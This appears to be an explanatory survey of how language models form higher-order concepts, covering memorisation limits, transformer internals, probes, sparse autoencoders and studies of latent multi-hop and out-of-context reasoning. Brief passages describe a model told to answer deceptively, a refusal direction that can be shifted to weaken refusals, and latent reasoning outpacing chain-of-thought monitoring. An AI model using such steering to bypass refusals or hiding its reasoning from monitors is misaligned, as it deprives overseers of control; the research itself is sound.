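# Higher-Order Concepts in Large Language Models: How Learned Patterns Combine into Knowledge, Skills and Capabilities

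## What counts as a higher-order concept

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by running a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers until the network predicts each next word well. The finished program can do tasks whose answers no single training document contains, such as answering questions about a person when the information is scattered over thousands of pages, judging whether a comment is abusive, or adding two numbers that never appeared together in the training text.

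The term "higher-order concept" comes from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers who needed words for the different things one might want a model to forget. On their account, a higher-order concept arises when a model combines what its training text contained with what follows from the patterns in that text. The definition alone does not settle how the combining works, how anyone can tell that it has happened, or whether a real boundary separates a simple deduction from an ability such as arithmetic.

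### Observed, latent and higher-order

Bogen and colleagues define observed information as data "explicitly presented to the model during training". If the training text includes a sentence that gives Susan's phone number as 555-123-4567, that sentence is observed information, and so are the number alone and the set of all training documents that mention Susan.

Latent information does not appear explicitly in the training data, but it can be obtained from the trained model through the patterns the model has learned. Suppose the training data contains one sentence about Carlos going to a birthday party at Susan's house this Thursday and another about Susan living in Philadelphia. The statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday appears in no document, but a model may produce it. The statement may be false, since Carlos could attend by video call, but it still counts as latent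 information because the term covers whatever the learned patterns produce, including errors.

Whether a statement is latent depends on the training data, not on what the statement is about. If even one training document reported Carlos's trip, the same statement would be observed information. To show that a model deduced the statement, an experimenter must first rule out such a document, which is hard when the training text runs to trillions of words.

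Higher-order concepts are combinations of latent and observed information that appear in the model as "complex and coherent abstractions, knowledge, capabilities, or skills". The examples that Bogen and colleagues give are varied. They include "person" and "people", which a model perhaps generalises from the relations between individual persons. Other examples are Spiderman, Marie Curie, basketball, justice, toxicity, artistic style, Cubism and gravity. The list also includes mathematical reasoning, which is an activity rather than an idea.

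They offer the definition "for convenience", to match how machine-learning researchers already talk, and remark that their paper is not about metaphysics. They place latent information on a spectrum of complexity, from simple deductions to much more complex patterns, which the literature often calls capabilities or emergent abilities. Because nothing marks the point at which latent information becomes complex enough to count as a higher-order concept, they call their definition "somewhat arbitrary" and decline to set a threshold.

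That is a sensible choice for a policy paper, but it means that Carlos's whereabouts and mathematical reasoning differ only in degree. A single scale of complexity could easily group together several unrelated mechanisms. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at how models produce each concept.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use the word "concept" somewhat differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Something as simple as the colour red qualifies, and so might a unit that a network relies on but people have no name for. This definition is useful because it suggests a test. If a model has a concept, the same internal pattern should appear wherever the text involves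 that concept, whatever the wording.

### Why predicting words yields more than copies

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the training text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is one bit if *p* was 1/2 and ten bits if *p* was 1/1024. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to nudge each of the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the penalty. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text (pretraining) and often continue with a smaller, chosen set (fine-tuning).

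Language models learn facts and rules through training, without anyone entering them by hand. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives two examples of things models learn that no programmer specifies, that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" requires an object.

A model can lower its penalty by storing training text word for word, and models do store some of it. But a stored sentence about where Susan lives doesn't help the model predict a sentence about where Ahmed lives. Learning that a place name tends to follow "lives in" lowers the penalty on both sentences and on new sentences like them.

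Limited storage has a similar effect. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper mentions a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If the same rate held at that size, the model could store roughly one bit per 500 tokens, far too little to keep a copy of the text.

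Morris and colleagues then repeated the exercise with real text. To separate memorisation from general learning, they measured how many fewer bits a trained model needs to encode a passage than a larger, more widely trained model does. Models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, this memorisation fell and the models relied more on reusable patterns.

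*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels on a different family of models and arrives at about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 bits is not universal. The argument still holds at the lower figure, because a model that can store less has even less room for copying.

It is hard to tell from an answer alone whether a model recalled it or worked it out. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that includes the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that later gives the right digits may have stored or calculated them.

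Abilities that arise in this way are often called "emergent", a word with two senses. In the broad sense, which CSET traces to the study of complex systems such as ant colonies and markets, every ability of a language model is emergent, because developers design only the network's basic structure and the training procedure and find out afterwards what the model can do. In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears abruptly and unpredictably in larger ones. Researchers dispute only whether abilities of the narrow kind exist.

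### A sentence on its way through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive teaching tool, illustrates this process with the fragment "Data visualization empowers". The example runs on GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use because it is small and easy to study.

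The program first splits the text into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2 Large, the list has 1,280 entries, according to *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025). The numbers change from layer to layer and are called the token's activation.

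Within each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). At the position of "powers", a head computes a "query" and compares it with the "key" it has computed at each position so far. The better the match, the larger the share of that position's content (its "value") the head copies. One head might copy "em", so that the activation at the last position comes to represent "empowers" rather than "powers". Another might copy "visualization", the subject of the verb. A head can copy only from the current token and earlier ones, because the later ones are what the model has to predict.

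A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the activation at each position separately. Barez and colleagues report that MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of a layer is simple:

activation after the layer = activation before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each component only adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can split a final activation into the contributions of each head and MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at "powers" into a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

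A model's parameters stay the same from one text to the next, but it computes its activations afresh each time. The information in an answer can therefore come from the parameters, as a result of training, or from the prompt, which is the text that a user supplies. If a user types that Susan lives in Philadelphia and then asks where Susan lives, the model will probably answer correctly even if its training text never mentioned Susan. That information is neither observed nor latent as defined above, because both terms refer to training.

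A model often uses both routes together. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model whose training data include nothing about a certain person but much about similar people. A user supplies the person's address and demographic details, and the model combines these with its learned patterns to reveal something about the person's health. Something similar happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. Reasoning without written steps, called latent reasoning, takes place within the activations and is much harder to observe.

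### Looking for concepts inside

A neuron is one of the individual numbers that a network computes. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so a single neuron usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to some property of the text.

Researchers often treat a feature as a direction. An activation with 1,280 entries is a point in a 1,280-dimensional space, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. How far the activation extends in that direction then indicates how strongly the concept is present, and pushing it further should shift the model's output to match. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but nonlinear features are also well documented.

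A space with 1,280 dimensions can hold at most 1,280 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more features than they have dimensions, with some overlap between features. That would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, although such neurons can arise in other ways too.

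The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the packing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. One half of it, the encoder, turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. The other half, the decoder *D*, tries to rebuild *h* from that list. Training in the standard version minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

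where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation and the second grows with the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry in *z* goes with one direction, a candidate feature. To name it, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and see what they have in common. The method has recovered millions of features from large models, but the results need care. Some features duplicate others, some general ones fail to respond because a more specific one has taken over part of their work, and some turn out to have no effect on what the model does. When researchers trace how several features, heads or MLPs together carry out an identifiable computation, they call the result a circuit.

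If a researcher already has a concept in mind, a probe is simpler. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations. Probes take little compute to train, but their results can easily mislead. A probe that has only memorised which words are nouns will score well even if the activations contain no general notion of a noun. Researchers usually guard against this by training a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and counting only how much better the first probe scores.

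In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used this margin to track twelve linguistic properties, including parts of speech and named entity types, as two models trained. They also measured how sensitive the prediction penalty was to the directions that encode each property. This sensitivity reached its first clear peak before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. This fits the idea that the pressure to predict words builds the concepts, though the order of events is only suggestive.

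Even with a well-designed probe, a high score shows only that the information is available in the activations, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) stresses. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe can depend on largely different features from those that affect a model's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label True or False and told it to answer deceptively. An existing probe could detect from the model's activations whether a statement was true. Using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, they listed the features on which the probe depended most and, separately, those to which the model's own answer was most sensitive. Only about 12 per cent of the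 entries matched. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27 per cent. Removing equally large sets on which only the probe depended changed 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed 1 per cent. The model's answers remained well-formed throughout, so the changes do not reflect general damage.

The gap narrowed to about 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The intervention did not make the model honest, since nearly all the changed answers went from True to False, whether or not the statement was true. The experiment establishes that these features help to drive the answer, which the probe could not have shown.

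*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in an image model that counts objects. A probe could recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping them for activations from another image changed the model's answer. An intervention alone can therefore show that activations matter without revealing what information they carry, and the best studies use both probes and interventions.

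An intervention that changes a model's behavior may reveal only part of the mechanism behind it. For example, researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that affects refusal. Shifting the activations along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request, depending on which way they are shifted. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal. Other structures that have not been identified may have the same effect.

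## Combining two known facts

The simplest way for a model to go beyond its training text is to join two facts. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes one step, or hop, from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. They call Texas, the intermediate item that the question doesn't mention, the bridge entity.

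When a model can write out its reasoning, it can split the task of combining two facts into two easy steps. Latent two-hop reasoning, in which the model must answer immediately, is harder.

A correct answer does not prove that the model combined two facts. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so a model could learn to produce "Austin" whenever a text mentions Dallas and a capital, without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Researchers call such a direct link a shortcut. To rule it out, they can look for the bridge entity, here Texas, inside the model, or ask questions for which no shortcut could have formed.

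### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They first built a stand-in for the model's MLPs from 30 million features. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce the MLPs' computation, which makes it possible to trace how one feature influences another. They then used the stand-in to graph which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced "Austin".

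In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a second group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. That group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route to "Austin", so the model uses both routes at once.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

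In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same analysis on a sentence about Oakland to find the features that represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the sentence about Dallas and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas could not have produced that answer, so the model must have a step that maps a state to its capital, and that step must work on states other than the one it would normally receive. Some of the places they tried were not US states, and the features for these had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed, perhaps because such places fit the step less well.

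This is good evidence that a model can combine two facts internally, but weak evidence of how often models do so. It comes from one sentence, which Lindsey and colleagues chose because the analysis worked, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Questions without a shortcut

Measuring how often models succeed requires many questions that they cannot answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a set of 7,232. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. However, a model could answer this question by a shortcut, because an American actress and her country often appear together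 on the web.

They therefore dropped every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. This collection stood in for the models' training text, which the companies behind most models do not release. They also searched the web with Google for the query types on which models did best, and the results remained strong.

A model can also guess. "United States" is a likely end to any sentence about a host country, whoever the sentence mentions. To catch this, Yang and colleagues gave each model the question again with the name removed ("In the year the person was born..."). If the model still gave the right answer, they did not count that question. They also threw out answers in which the model had written the bridge entity first. Their measure, latent composability, is then

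latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly ÷ questions for which the model knows both single facts

with the guessable questions left out of both numbers. The division matters because a model that has never learned the year of Johansson's birth cannot fairly fail at combining it with something else.

The best models of 2024 did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.5 per cent with countries and 5.7 per cent with years, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 6.7 per cent. Nearly all the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall scores were only 7.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 8.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The country scores are based on only 166 of the 7,232 questions.

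The models struggled with latent reasoning, which here means combining the facts without writing out the steps. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose from 7.6 to 92.8 per cent. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family at latent reasoning, but much better when they could write out the steps.

To learn why countries work so much better than years as bridge entities, Yang and colleagues examined the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model. They copied the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then named the bridge entity. It did so more often for countries than for years, so part of the difference arises at the first step, identifying the bridge entity. They suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together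 or in combination, which would give models practice at combining them.

Shortcuts were a serious problem for earlier work. In an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the first and last items of 85 per cent of the questions appeared together in a single public training collection. Yang and colleagues built a comparison set with the same mix of question types but no safeguards against shortcuts, and models scored about three times as high on it as on the set with safeguards.

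OLMo 7B allowed a stricter check because its developers published its training text in the order it was used, along with copies of the model saved during training. For 110 two-hop questions, OLMo learned both single facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, in 12 cases after learning both single facts. The first and last items had never appeared together in any text it had been trained on. So a small model can learn some latent reasoning from ordinary pretraining, although it rarely uses it.

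### Invented facts

Even a careful search of documents can miss something, such as a nickname or a page outside the collection. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts, so no existing document could supply a shortcut. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

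To help the models learn to combine facts, they also included the two-hop question and its answer in the training data for 450 of 693 such chains. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, each in 30 different wordings, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without writing they did no better than chance. Accuracy can miss partial success, so Balesni and colleagues also looked at the probabilities in the two models that allowed it. These models gave the right city about the same probability as a city drawn at random from the other answers, so they showed no sign of partial success.

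One possible cause is the order of the layers that store the two facts. A transformer passes through its layers once per token, so it can use the bridge entity to look up the second fact only if it stores that fact in a later layer than the first. If facts were scattered at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50 per cent rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but this made almost no difference. They then added a training penalty that pushed the model to form the bridge entity in a middle layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

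The models could, however, combine the facts when both had appeared in the same training document. A shortcut is possible again in that case, because the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. The models could also combine the facts when both were in the prompt, even among ten unrelated chains. The attention heads can then access both statements directly, and the model does not have to recall either from its parameters.

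More surprisingly, a model succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator, whom the model already knew from pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99 per cent of the time and the real one about 65 per cent of the time. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing out any intermediate steps. Because Nadia is invented, the model could not have already learned a direct link between her and Scala's creator, so this is strong evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. It is unclear why the model succeeded here, since it learned Nadia's preference through the same kind of fine-tuning that had failed when both facts were new.

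Balesni and colleagues suggest that a two-hop question requires the bridge entity to work as both the output of the first step and the input of the second. The model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, and to use Hay as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Nothing in the training on single facts makes these two forms of Hay alike. This explanation remained a guess until researchers could observe the process in a model small enough to control completely.

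### A small model trained from scratch

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 outgoing relations to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. The model was given only symbols, but a question can be pictured as three tokens, "Dallas, state, capital", with the answer "Austin".

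The model trained on all 40,000 single facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. The questions used only 95 per cent of the facts, the "practised" facts, which the model had practice in combining. The model learned the other 5 per cent, the "unpractised" facts, only as single facts.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the model new two-hop questions in which both facts, only the first, only the second, or neither had been practised, meaning that the model had used them in combinations before. After long training, the model answered all the questions correctly when both facts were practised, and more than 80 per cent when only the second was. It got almost none right when the second fact was unpractised, whether or not the first was practised.

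This pattern may explain the results with invented facts. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the tested facts had appeared only on their own, so the model had no practice in combining the second fact with another, and it failed. Scala's creator was a fact from pretraining, and ordinary text often combines such facts, so the model may well have had the practice it needed. However, this explanation is an inference across two very different set-ups. It also does not account for the trouble the fine-tuned models had forming the bridge entity in new questions, which the small model eventually learned to do.

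The small model answered the training questions almost perfectly after relatively few steps, but began to answer new ones only much later. Researchers call such delayed generalisation "grokking". Boshi Wang and colleagues had found it in two-hop questions in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues used their method of building the data. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) write that the models in that earlier work came to answer new questions after long training, but only if the bridge entity had already served as a bridge in training.

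To see what changes during the delay, Zhang and colleagues converted the activations from each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After 3,000 training steps, the model already answered the training questions correctly, but it had memorised the answers to whole questions. The answer became likely although the bridge entity had barely formed. After 100,000 steps, the model reached the correct answers by combining facts. The bridge entity stood out clearly by layer 5 at the position of the first relation ("state" in the example), and the answer began to take shape only in the layers above, at the position of the second relation ("capital").

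Zhang and colleagues used an intervention to find out what had made the difference. If a model has learned that both Dallas and Houston are in Texas, and it has a single internal pattern for Texas, the pattern it forms after "Houston, state" should work just as well in a question about Dallas. At layer 5, they replaced the activation for the bridge entity (Texas in this example) with one for the same entity taken from another fact, then checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Replacing the activation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on it.

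Early in training, the exchange usually failed because the model represented the same entity differently depending on which fact had led to it. Later, the exchange began to work with activations from practised facts, and at about the same time the model began to answer new questions that combined two practised facts. Later still, the exchange worked with activations from unpractised facts, and the model began to answer questions in which only the first fact was unpractised. The timing suggests that the model can combine facts once it represents the bridge entity the same way, whichever fact led to it.

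### Why the second fact needs practice

Even with a common pattern for Texas, the model still fails when the second fact is unpractised. Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to the different functions of the lower and upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, such as the capital of Texas, the lower layers retrieve the answer. By layer 5 the activation represents Austin, and the upper layers only convert that representation into the word "Austin".

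In a two-hop question, the lower layers get from Dallas to Texas, and the upper layers then have to retrieve the capital of Texas. Training on single facts doesn't give the upper layers this ability. They learn it only from two-hop questions, and only for the facts that those questions use. The model therefore has the fact about Texas, but in layers that have already run by the time it identifies the state.

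Two tests support this account. For single facts, Zhang and colleagues could predict the final activation from the one at layer 5 with a fixed matrix *W*,

*h*<sub>final</sub> ≈ *W* *h*<sub>5</sub>

which is what one would expect if the upper layers merely convert a finished answer into a word. For two-hop questions, the same kind of formula fitted clearly worse. They also blocked the attention heads from fetching information from the earlier token. In layers 6 to 8, this hardly affected single facts but brought accuracy on two-hop questions down to nearly zero. In the lower layers, the effect was reversed.

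If the account is right, teaching the upper layers the missing facts should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 further on the unpractised single facts, presented as activations from layer 5 instead of words. The model improved substantially on the questions it had failed, without seeing any new two-hop questions.

A neater remedy is a looped transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers and then runs the resulting activations through the same stack again. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same parameters as the lower four, so the knowledge available on the first pass was also available on the second. The table compares the results with those of standard training.

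| First fact | Second fact | Standard training | Looped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| practised | unpractised | almost 0% | 97% |
| unpractised | unpractised | almost 0% | 84% |

Results for looped models vary with the set-up. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere report the last figure as 60 per cent, and a looped model with only four layers reached about 10 per cent. On ordinary English sentences about real entities, looped models correctly answered 74 to 79 per cent of questions when only the second fact was unpractised, and 62 to 66 per cent when both facts were unpractised.

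Looping alone is not always enough for a model to combine two facts. In a similar artificial world, Zhang and Chen trained models on two-hop sentences about one group of entities and tested them on another group, for which the models had seen only single facts. A plain looped transformer answered at most 1.2 per cent of the questions correctly. It had two or four combinations to learn from per single fact, compared with roughly seven per practised fact in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen think this difference could explain the low score.

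Zhang and Chen got much better results with a looped design that they call Baton. Between the two passes, Baton converts the bridge entity back into the form it would have as a word in the text. This removes the mismatch between output and input that Balesni and colleagues had suspected. Two of the three versions of Baton answered nearly all the questions correctly. When Zhang and Chen instead fed the raw activation into the second pass, the model failed, even though it had found the right bridge entity for almost every question.

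These successes came from training the model only on the final answer, as Boshi Wang and colleagues had also done, but real language models train on every token. In a phrase such as "the birthplace of the mother of Ann", or its equivalent in the artificial language, the model must also predict the next word at the position where the bridge entity should form, and the two tasks can conflict. One version of Baton failed completely under ordinary training until Zhang and Chen removed the next-word prediction at that position.

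The best version reached an average of 78 per cent under ordinary training, then fell to 49 per cent as training went on. By then it could still recall all the single facts and find the bridge entity for most questions, but it could no longer take the second step. Zhang and Chen ruled out several explanations for this but did not find the cause.

### Newer models and longer chains

The leading models of 2024 were poor at latent reasoning, and larger models seemed to do only slightly better. Models have since improved. In tests from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of a new set of two-hop questions, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, correctly answered 9.7 per cent.

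The questions in these tests link unrelated facts, usually through a number. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text would connect Tesla with radon in this way, and each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent.

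A three-hop question adds a third fact. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state to join the United States was Nebraska, and Nebraska's state flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro could name the flower given only Pushkin's age at death as a starting point. It answered 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 3.9 per cent for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

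Gemini's scores were obtained with filler tokens. The numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question. They are irrelevant to the answer but give the model 300 more positions at which to compute before it responds. Without them, Gemini scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and 18 per cent on three-hop questions. Filler raised the two-hop score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 17 to 31 per cent. The later Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so scores have not risen steadily from one model to the next.

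Google does not let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so the researchers had to start the model's answer for it and count any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in hidden text, which would make its scores too high. The awkward procedure could also have made them too low.

Recalling two facts at once is easier for models than using one to find the other. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89 per cent of questions that required adding two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death. It can look up both numbers at the same time, whereas in a two-hop question it needs the first fact before it can look up the second. Each further hop has to fit into the remaining layers.

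Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, shows how late this ability can appear. He trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of text, and tested them on one of the simplest possible two-hop questions. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

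Nearly all the models did little better than guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the year directly, so the difficulty was in combining the statements.

The 50 per cent is not comparable with Gemini's 60, because Allen-Zhu put the facts in the prompt, whereas Gemini had to recall them, and because his models had only been pretrained. In tests by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct could combine facts given in a prompt. It is the same size as Allen-Zhu's models, but Meta trained it on far more text and then fine-tuned it. The amount and kind of training evidently matter as well as the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning that combines facts early in pretraining,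 because he doubts that a short later stage can add a skill the model lacks.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that pretraining matters too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. Perplexity is another way of expressing the prediction penalty. If a model's penalty averages *b* bits per token, its perplexity is 2<sup>*b*</sup>, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Latent reasoning thus seems to improve as models get better at predicting ordinary text, even though nobody trains for it directly.

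OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture help. Looping is an obvious candidate, and draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. But OpenAI does not credit that design for Astra's greater ability to work without written steps.

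## Inferring what no document states

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts, each stated in some training document. A model can also learn something that no document states, if thousands of documents each contain a small piece of evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model draws a general conclusion from many particular cases, and out-of-context because those cases appear in the training data, not in the prompt.

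Researchers worried that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. To test this, they withheld some harmless facts and trained models only on hints about them.

### A city without a name

Treutlein and colleagues gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short exchanges, each giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city identified by its real name. In one exchange, City 50337 was 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city, so the model could not identify it from its neighbours. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance so that the figures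 would not match any the model had memorised in pretraining.

Distances can identify a place because each one confines it to a circle. Take a flat map marked in thousands of kilometres, with city A at (0, 0) and city B at (2.8, 0), and suppose the hidden city is 2.6 from A and 3.0 from B. Its coordinates (*x*, *y*) then satisfy

*x*² + *y*² = 2.6²

(*x* − 2.8)² + *y*² = 3.0²

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5.6*x* − 7.84 = −2.24, so *x* = 1 and *y* is either 2.4 or −2.4. The circles cross at these two points, and we need a third distance to choose between them. If city C is at (1, −1.6), it is 4.0 from (1, 2.4) and 0.8 from (1, −2.4), so if the reported distance is 4,000 kilometres, the correct point is (1, 2.4).

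The same reasoning works on a globe. Random errors turn each circle into a band, so it takes many more distances to narrow down the position. To name the city, the model also needs information about which city lies there, which it can only have learned in pretraining. There is no evidence that the model solves equations like these. The equations show only that the exchanges together determine the answer, although no single exchange contains it.

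When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also answer a two-hop question whose first fact, the city's identity, they had to infer. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they assigned 57 per cent probability to the dish from the city's own country, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

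Paris is a likely answer to almost any question about an unnamed city, so these scores need a baseline. For open questions, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave each answer regardless of which code name they asked about. For multiple-choice questions, they used the scores of GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

The researchers also gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the exchanges in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer, but it did no better than its baseline. If the model cannot work out the city from distances in the prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling memorised distances when questioned. The inference more likely takes place during training, as the parameters change.

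Two features of the design made the task easier than the deleted-fact problem that motivated it. First, every exchange opened with an explanation that a company had given codes to real cities, so the model did not have to infer that "City 50337" was a city. Second, the five cities are famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

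### Coins and functions

A single coin flip gives almost no information about a coin's bias, far less than a single distance gives about a city's location. In another of the five tasks that Treutlein and colleagues devised, each training example reported one flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70 per cent of the time for half of the models and 80 per cent of the time for the rest. Telling a 70 per cent coin from an 80 per cent coin with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model that can do it must have combined evidence from more than a hundred examples.

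The models did this only weakly. Asked to choose between 70 and 80 per cent, all of them preferred 80, but those trained on the 80 per cent coins preferred it more strongly. From the strength of the preference, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models had also learned an exaggerated bias in training, predicting an 80 per cent coin as if it landed on its favoured side about 97 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 could not reliably say whether a coin was fair.

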